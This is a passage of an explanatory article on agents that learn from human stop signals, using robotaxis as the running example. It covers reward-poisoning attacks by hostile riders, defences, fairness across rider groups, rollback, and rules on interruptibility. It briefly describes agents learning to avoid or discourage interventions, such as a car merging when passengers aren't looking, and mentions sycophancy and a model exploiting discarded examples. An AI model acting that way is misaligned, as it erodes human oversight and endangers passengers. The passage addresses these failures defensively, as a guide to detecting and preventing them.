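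Developers can also train a learner against simulated attackers. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a network to work out from past rewards which of five options gives the most reward, while the attackers learned to falsify those rewards. The table shows how much reward each method lost over 500 choices, compared with always choosing the best option. Both attacks falsified 40% of the rewards.

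| Method | No attack | Random falsification | Attack designed for that method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| An older robust method | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The new method cut the loss from a targeted attack by about 70% or more. It did worse than both older methods with random falsification, and worse than Thompson sampling with clean data. It also had to be trained against the kind of attacker it would face. Its loss rose to 88.1 against an attacker that adapted to its choices. A version trained against adaptive attackers reduced that loss to 37.1, but had a loss of 21.3 when nobody attacked.

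Another obstacle to using this method with stops is that Sasnauskas and colleagues told the network during training which option was best. A taxi company doesn't know how much a manoeuvre really bothers its passengers, so it could provide correct answers only for imaginary passengers.

As a defence, Bose and colleagues use their limits on an attacker's damage to choose settings, such as how quickly the system learns from each new example, that balance worst-case damage against ordinary performance. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the data corrupted, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limit. In a test on ratings of a chatbot's answers, poorly chosen settings left the system more vulnerable. For a taxi company, slower learning would reduce the effect of hostile stops but also delay the response to honest ones.

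#### Reviewing stops before training on them

A company can also hold back each update until its staff have reviewed the stops behind it. Reviewing every stop would be expensive. A service with a million trips a month and a 2% stop rate has 20,000 stops, which would take 1,000 hours to review at three minutes each. But staff can begin with the estimates that have changed most. The 69 stops behind the false estimate for the resident's street would take about three and a half hours.

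Slower updates also make it harder for an attacker to see which tactics worked, but passengers have to put up with a bad manoeuvre for longer. A reviewer watching a video can't see why somebody pressed the stop button, and when people withhold stops, there is nothing to review, so staff also need to sample trips in which nobody pressed the button.

### The same 69 stops from two groups

On the resident's street, 50 hostile stops brought the total to 69 in 1,000 trips. Suppose another street has the same record, but its 50 extra stops come from wheelchair users because the car pulls up at a kerb they can't use. If the agent can't tell one kerb from another, it learns to avoid that street as well. The hostile riders wanted the car to avoid the first street, but avoiding the second leaves the wheelchair users without a taxi.

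If each rider made one trip, discarding the highest 5% of verdicts leaves 19 stops in 950 trips, or 2%, as if the 50 riders had never travelled. This fully protects the street from the hostile riders, but it also erases the wheelchair users' complaint. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two groups produce identical records.

The same conflict arises in federated learning. Some systems give more weight to participants whom the current model serves badly, which makes their updates larger. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the size of an update is then not enough to tell these honest participants from an attacker who has inflated theirs. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attacker whose updates look normal in size and accuracy but make the model less fair. A filter that removes outliers could therefore exclude the honest participants and let this second attacker through.

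*FUSE* uses a small set of trusted, labelled examples to tell the two apart. A taxi company could get something similar by paying people to take rides and explain every stop. The testers would have to include the kinds of people whom a filter might exclude. If 5% of riders use wheelchairs, a random panel of 20 testers has a 36% chance of including none, and a system that relied on such a panel might treat wheelchair users' stops as suspicious.

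The company can also look for evidence outside the stop record. The car's log may show that its ramp came out and went back in without anybody leaving. Attackers can falsely claim to have had trouble with the kerb, but the company may be able to check the kerb's height on a map. Asking riders to prove a disability would be a stronger check, but it would burden people the car had already failed and give the company sensitive medical information.

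A better test is to fix the problem that riders describe, for example by having the taxis pull up at a lowered kerb 30 metres away. If the extra stops came from wheelchair users, the number of stops should fall to about 20 in the next 1,000 trips. If they came from residents who want the taxis gone, it should stay near 69. The residents could pretend to be satisfied, but then the taxis would keep using their street.

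The same test helps detect prejudice. Riders who stop the taxi because it drives too fast past a school should stop it less often once it slows down. If riders are satisfied only when the taxi avoids a neighbourhood, the company should examine why before it lets the agent learn anything from their stops. The test takes time and requires someone who understands the complaint well enough to propose a remedy.

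The company can keep the 50 disputed stops out of training without deleting them. It should still count them in its statistics and send them to someone who can investigate, because Cursor's coding model learned to exploit examples that Cursor had discarded.

### Before and after release

Before each release, a company can run the new model on a fixed set of trips that includes the districts and manoeuvres it might have learned to avoid. The company needs to count successful trips as well as stops, because in one experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, interventions became rarer while the success rate collapsed.

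The company should therefore measure completed trips as a share of requests rather than of trips that began. Suppose the old model accepts 98 of 100 requests and passengers stop four of those trips, which leaves 94 completed. The new model accepts 80 of 100 requests and passengers stop one, which leaves 79. The stop rate has fallen from 4.1% to 1.3%, but 15 more people have failed to reach their destination.

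#### Comparing groups

An overall completion rate can stay high even when the system often fails a small group of riders. If 95% of riders complete 98% of their trips, and the completion rate for the other 5% falls from 96% to 60%, the overall rate falls only from 97.9% to 96.1%. Something similar happened in the federated-learning test, where the ordinary model under attack still had an overall accuracy of 68%, although it found almost none of the rare cases.

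Smaller changes are hard to detect in small groups. If a group's completion rate falls from 96% to 90%, 100 trips before the update and 100 after are too few to rule out chance with much confidence. Four hundred of each would usually be enough. The company also needs to know who belongs to the group, which may mean asking for information that people would rather not give.

Once a company finds a gap, it can give the affected group more weight in training. *APPA* (2026) does this for language models, giving more weight to groups that the model has served worse in the past. When all groups are doing almost equally well, it returns to a plain average to avoid overcorrecting.

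Overcorrection is a danger in theory. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs and also influences them. In the model, giving the minority extra weight improves what people learn only when the groups are moderately segregated, and makes it worse when they mix a lot or hardly at all. Because the model is about beliefs rather than stops, it offers little guidance on how much weight a taxi company should use, but it is a good reason to measure the effect of any change in weights.

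People who never get a taxi don't appear in trip records, so the company has to track waiting times and refused requests by district to notice them. It could also guarantee each district a minimum number of trips, whatever cost the agent has estimated. At 20 trips a day, the 100 trips that reduced the avoided district's false cost from 1.7 to 1.1 would take five days. Until the trips correct the estimate, the company gives up some reward, and some frightened passengers have to travel through a place they would rather avoid.

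#### Going back to an earlier model

Tests will not catch every problem, so a company can release an update to a few cars first and compare them with cars that still use the old model. The company also needs to be able to withdraw the update. OpenAI was able to begin withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o after three days because it had an earlier version to return to.

If hostile riders caused the problem, restoring the old model leaves their stops in the training data, and a new model trained on the same data will probably have the same fault. The company therefore needs to know which stops it used to train each version, so that it can remove the bad ones and retrain. Restoring the old model also brings back any faults that the update had fixed, so the decision is hard when the update made the car safer for some people and less safe for others.

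### Keeping the stop separate from the lesson

None of these filters should affect whether the car stops, because a rider whom the company suspects of sabotage may be having a heart attack. The stop button should work independently of the software that training changes, and the training system should receive only a record of each press. The company can then delay, discount or discard that record without making the button less reliable.

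This separation prevents the agent from refusing a stop, but the agent can still learn to discourage one. For example, a car could merge mostly when the passenger isn't looking. To check for this, the company can compare how the car drives when its passengers are attentive and when they are distracted. It can also have testers press the button at random moments and check that the car stops promptly and safely every time.

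### What official texts require

A scientific meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls for doing so. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's own reasoning and include milder options than a complete shutdown, such as slowing the agent down.

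This is guidance, not law. It covers stopping an agent and undoing what it has done, such as by restoring a deleted file, but not what the agent may learn from being interrupted. A company could follow it closely and still train its taxis to avoid a district that riders fear.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a car, this would presumably mean stopping at the side of the road rather than in the middle of a junction.

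Article 15 is more relevant to training. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. This description fits an agent that avoids a district and so never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. Article 15 also requires appropriate measures against data poisoning. It doesn't mention stop signals, but both duties would apply to a high-risk system that learned from them.

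These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The list includes software that allocates work based on employees' behaviour, so the two articles could apply to an agent that assigns shifts and learns from resignations. They don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to separate vehicle-approval rules. An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk.

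China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are more relevant to companion apps that pressure users to stay. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to leave and not to obstruct users who wanted to go. The service had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword.

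The draft also prohibited providers from training on users' interaction data without their separate consent, unless other laws allowed it. A record of when people leave would presumably count as interaction data, so this clause comes closer to regulating training on stops than the Singapore principle or Article 14 does. But a provider that gets consent can still misunderstand why users leave. Only the final text is binding, so a company that operates in China would have to check each of these duties against it.
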